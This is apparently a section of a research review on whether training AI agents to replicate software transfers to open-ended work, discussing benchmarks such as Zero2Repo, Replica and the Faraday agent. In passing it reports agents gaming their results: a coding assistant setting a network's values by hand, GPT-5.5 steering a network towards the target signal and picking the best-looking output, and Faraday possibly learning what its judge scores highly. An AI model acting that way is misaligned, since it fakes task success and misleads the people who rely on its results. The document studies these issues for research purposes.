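Small differences will be hard to detect. Even with three runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues' estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, and on DeepSWE it is 7 points. Training each group with several random seeds would show whether the differences between groups are larger than those between runs that differ only in seed. This is affordable at MindForge's scale. One run of its trained model through ProgramBench used 11.6 billion tokens, or about $12,000 at $1 per million, and the other benchmarks have shorter tasks.

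If all the groups gained about equally on SWE-bench and DeepSWE, the benefit would come from long practice with a good teacher, and trainers could choose whichever tasks were cheapest. If the replication group led only on RepoZero and NL2Repo-Bench, it would have learned mostly how to rebuild software. If it also fixed issues better than the group trained on fixing them, that would strongly support the 2025 proposal.

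## Transfer to open-ended work

The groups that trained agents to rebuild software tested them only on programming and other command-line tasks, all with automatic graders. There is therefore only argument and indirect evidence about whether the skills would also help with work that has no fixed goal. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubted that replication training would help with such work.

### What a replication task decides in advance

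When an agent starts rebuilding gron, other people have already decided what to build, what counts as correct, and when the job is finished. It is finished when the copy behaves identically to the original, though the agent may misjudge whether it has reached that point.

Gron's original author had to notice that ordinary search tools handle nested records badly, think of flattening them, and choose which options were worth adding. No test could have shown in advance that people would want the result.

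A replication task gives an agent no practice at judging whether it is working on the right thing. In open-ended work, a person can do every step competently and still spend the time on the wrong thing. Someone designing a new product has to find out what people need, and often learns that the first idea was wrong. A project manager has to choose between conflicting goals, using reports from colleagues that may be late or mistaken. A researcher has to guess which of many answerable questions deserves months of work, and sometimes has to abandon the chosen question halfway through.

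### The case for transfer

Models trained on the narrow objective of predicting the next word learned to translate, summarise and answer questions, because predicting varied text well draws on many abilities. Barnett and colleagues hoped that training on replication would also teach broader abilities. The grader rewards only matching behaviour, but matching thousands of different programs may require abilities that are useful elsewhere.

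Long tasks in different fields also go wrong in similar ways. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe four things an agent has to do in any of them: choose a sensible next goal, track the situation accurately, remember the overall requirements while fixing details, and check that the work is finished. Their example is a review of a company's software subscriptions. An agent might convert every contract to a monthly cost to compare them, and so overlook an annual contract that renews automatically next week. Similarly, an agent rebuilding a compiler can lose sight of a requirement while it repairs a small fault. If replication training makes such lapses rarer in general, it should also help with managing a project.

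Exploring a program without its source code also resembles experimental science, since the agent has to work out rules from the results of its own trials.

However, replication tasks are less varied than the text used for text prediction, which weakens the comparison. Both objectives are narrow, but the text included medicine, law, letters and fiction, while most replication tasks involve small command-line programs that run offline. The argument for transfer is more plausible if replication only has to teach good working habits, because pretraining already covers other fields.

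### Working without an oracle

An agent that can run the original program never has to judge on its own whether an answer is right. It can check against the original's output, which is available immediately, takes almost no effort to get and is correct by definition. A product designer can consult customers, but they answer slowly, disagree and change their minds. In Surge AI's coding run, Mehta and colleagues gave agents no reference solution, partly so that the agents would have to produce their own evidence that their work was correct.

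Trainers could do the same with replication tasks by taking the original away. *Zero2Repo* tests agents under those conditions. The agent starts with an empty folder, a document describing what the software must do, and a list of the functions and commands that the hidden tests will use. One task is to build a library for reading TOML, a format for configuration files. The document says the library must let users choose how decimal numbers are converted. The hidden tests check that 0.1 is converted without a rounding error and that the chosen conversion isn't applied to whole numbers.

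Eighteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each of the 17 tasks once, and 134 of the 306 attempts succeeded. Of the 121 unsuccessful attempts that received a full grade, 95 passed at least 90 percent of the tests. Another 28 attempts ran out of time, and in 19 more the agent stopped without submitting anything.

So agents can often build a program correctly without an original to consult, if someone has written down what it should do. In some cases they may be relying on memory instead. The first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that the models have probably seen, and agents succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts at those. They succeeded in 34 of 108 attempts at the other six, although those tasks may be harder.

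*Zero2Repo* didn't train any agents, so it can't show whether practice with an oracle helps on tasks that lack one. There is a little evidence that it does within programming, since Chen and colleagues' model improved on NL2Repo-Bench even without tests. But both benchmarks give the agent a document in place of the oracle. An agent with an open-ended job would also have to work out what that document should contain.

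### When a better program scores worse

Exact matching penalises a copy that corrects the original's faults. Training on thousands of such tasks could teach a model to treat existing behaviour as correct by definition. That habit would make it worse at designing a replacement for an old booking system, whose users probably want its faults removed.

One reply is that following an exact specification is a useful skill, and a model can learn to follow one exactly only when it is asked to. Trainers can also mix in tasks that reward improvement, as RL on GPU kernels already does by rewarding speed. A trainer could plant known faults in a program, ask the agent for a better version, and test whether the faults are gone and everything else still works.

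The studies of replication training don't measure whether copying makes a model less willing to improve things. A researcher could easily check this by giving the model the same faulty programs before and after training, asking it to write something better, and counting how many faults it fixes each time. If the number falls, trainers should add tasks that reward improvements.

### Fields without a specification

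Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most fields lack the material an AI system would need for practice. He mainly disputes the belief that automating AI research would quickly produce superhuman ability at everything, but the argument also applies to replication training.

Reed points out that in programming, the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, referring to a round of investment in a young company. He compares learning from descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

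Reed has two objections to simulating the missing work. First, developers couldn't tell whether a higher score in the simulation meant better work in reality. Even in programming, he says, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. Whether customers will buy a product depends on preferences they reveal only when it goes on sale, so a simulator would have to invent those preferences.

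The first objection is weaker than Reed suggests. Models trained with these imperfect graders have become much better at programming, so a grader can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. The second objection is stronger, at least for designing products or negotiating, but it applies less to mathematics or machine learning, where a researcher can test many ideas on a computer.

Both objections also mainly concern how a model becomes an expert in a field, so they count heavily against the idea that replication training could lead straight to automating all jobs, but less against the modest claim that it makes a model more careful and persistent at jobs it already partly understands.

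### One general ability or many separate skills

Training on thousands of tasks might teach an agent thousands of separate skills rather than a general ability. Reed thinks this is how RL mostly works. He notes that Mechanize, the company behind the replication proposal, describes an environment as what one engineer builds in a week to fix one observed failure in a leading model. He argues that if RL generalised well, AI companies would have shown it by now. Reed says that when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic about generalisation, all of Amodei's answers relied on an analogy with early pretraining.

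Ritchie and colleagues have since reported a result that is hard to explain if every skill is separate. This is the gain on SWE-bench Pro from office tasks that came up earlier. The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, had trained on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, report further results from the same training run:

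| Test | What the agent does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | Completes work like that in the training set | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Does long tasks with several tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Works with a user and tools in areas such as retail and banking | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Chooses and calls functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
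| SWE-bench Pro | Resolves issues in software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Does hard command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The model also worked differently on SWE-bench Pro. It ran a standard test in 73.3 percent of attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

Ritchie and colleagues found similar changes in office work and programming. One Toolathlon task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to a visit to the store. The untrained model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100 percent, wrote that this was strange and continued anyway. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a programming task, the untrained model correctly changed a program to preserve certain characters, but undid the change after finding an old test that required them to be removed. The trained model kept to the task's instructions.

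These examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they show training at its best. The trained model solved 77 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the untrained model had failed, but its total rose by only about 42, so it must have failed about 35 tasks that the untrained model had solved.

It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Before RL, the model imitated 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6. During RL, a low-scoring attempt could earn a reward of up to 0.40 for making six tool calls, using a variety of tools and finishing normally. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to keep trying and submit something. There was only one training run, and no comparison with an equal amount of training on code. Further passes through the same 363 tasks made the model worse.

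The main limitation for replication training is that training on office work improved programming, whereas the larger hopes for the proposal depend on programming improving other work. That may be harder. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that training helped the model use knowledge it already had from pretraining. If Reed is right about the internet, models have far more directly usable knowledge of programming than of management, so programming may be unusually easy to improve indirectly. The office tasks also had stated goals and automatic graders, so neither the training nor the tests were open-ended.

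### Training an agent to replicate research

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to open-ended work. It cites research by Kirgis and colleagues in which leading agents replicating research were good at the engineering but struggled with the science. This is some evidence that programming skill doesn't automatically bring scientific judgement.

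Replica is a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. Each task gives an agent a paper with one results figure removed, and the agent has to recreate the figure by running the experiment. It has one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor. Papers leave out many details, and the original experiment is often far too large for those limits, so the agent has to decide what a fair smaller version would be, although the paper still supplies the question and the claim to test.

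A faithful small experiment may produce different numbers from the original, so an exact comparison wouldn't work. Instead, a language model writes a marking guide (a *rubric*) for each task without seeing the missing figure. A judge, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's scaffold Codex, then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code and results. It scores how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent acted honestly.

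Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B that can delegate coding jobs to a stronger model. To reduce noise, they averaged three judgements of each attempt. The judge also estimated how much each of the agent's turns had contributed, which partly solves the problem of learning from a single score at the end of a long task.

Faraday trained on 242 machine-learning tasks. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 percent of the other 68 tasks, which come from scientific applications of AI. Before training, the same model in the same scaffold was the weakest of the agents, even though it could already delegate its coding. Falck and colleagues also improved GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, but this hardly narrowed its gap with Faraday.

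One task required a neural network that had learned to produce a regular pulse. When the network at first failed to learn, Faraday's coding assistant began setting the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped the assistant and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered its network towards the desired signal and then picked the version that looked best. A test of the final figure might not distinguish the two approaches, but a scientist would care about the difference.

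These results depend on the judge being reliable. Falck and colleagues compared its rankings of attempts with those of human experts, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Agreement averaged 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts. They deliberately chose tasks on which their judge disagreed with a simpler one, so agreement with experts may be higher on ordinary tasks. In a separate study of 41 cases where the judge put Faraday well ahead, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday on average. Faraday was also trained on this judge's scores, so part of its lead may come from learning what the judge scores highly.

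Falck and colleagues did not test original research. Their closest test was 20 "imagined" replications, for which Claude Opus 4.8 took ten papers and changed either the dataset or the claim. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. Falck and colleagues say Faraday innovates better "in a weak sense", but caution that they never checked the judge against human opinion on such tasks. Another model, not Faraday, had also chosen what to investigate.

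They see replication as the first step in a series of tasks that leave more and more for the agent to decide, and note that many human researchers also start by replicating work. The plan is reasonable, and the results on unfamiliar papers support its first step. But Faraday learned from loosely specified experiments and a judge that looked at its methods. An agent that rebuilds gron under exact matching has neither, so Faraday's success is weak evidence of what that agent would learn.

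### How to test for open-ended transfer

Chen and colleagues also started from Qwen3.6-27B, so a first experiment could compare their trained model with the untrained one on Replica's 68 test tasks, using Faraday's scaffold for both. If the trained model scored higher, rebuilding software would have helped with research whose methods are only partly specified. The tasks would still be programming, though, with the question supplied by the paper.

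A fuller test could use the same groups and controls as the experiment proposed for programming, plus a group trained on office tasks. Each model would then do jobs in which part of the goal is missing:

- plan a product for a client whose wishes conflict and who explains them only when asked;
- take over a project that is running late, and decide what to drop;
- propose a research question from a dataset, run a small trial, and decide whether to go on.

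Some of these jobs should rest on a false assumption, so that the best response is to say so or stop. Experts would compare the results in pairs without knowing which model produced them. They should judge the agent's choice of goal separately from its execution, because training on replication might improve only the execution.

A study comparing two models' work need not be expensive. If experts truly prefer one model's work 60 percent of the time, the study needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. Falck and colleagues paid their experts £150 per task, and at that rate the study would cost about £30,000 for each pair of models. But experts often disagree about open-ended work, so a real difference in quality might produce a preference weaker than 60 percent, which would take more comparisons to detect.

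If the replication group carried out its plans better but chose no better goals, Barnett and colleagues' doubts would look correct. If it also chose better goals than the other trained groups, that would be good evidence that replication teaches something general. If its goals got worse, that would suggest that practice at copying had made it too willing to accept whatever it was given.
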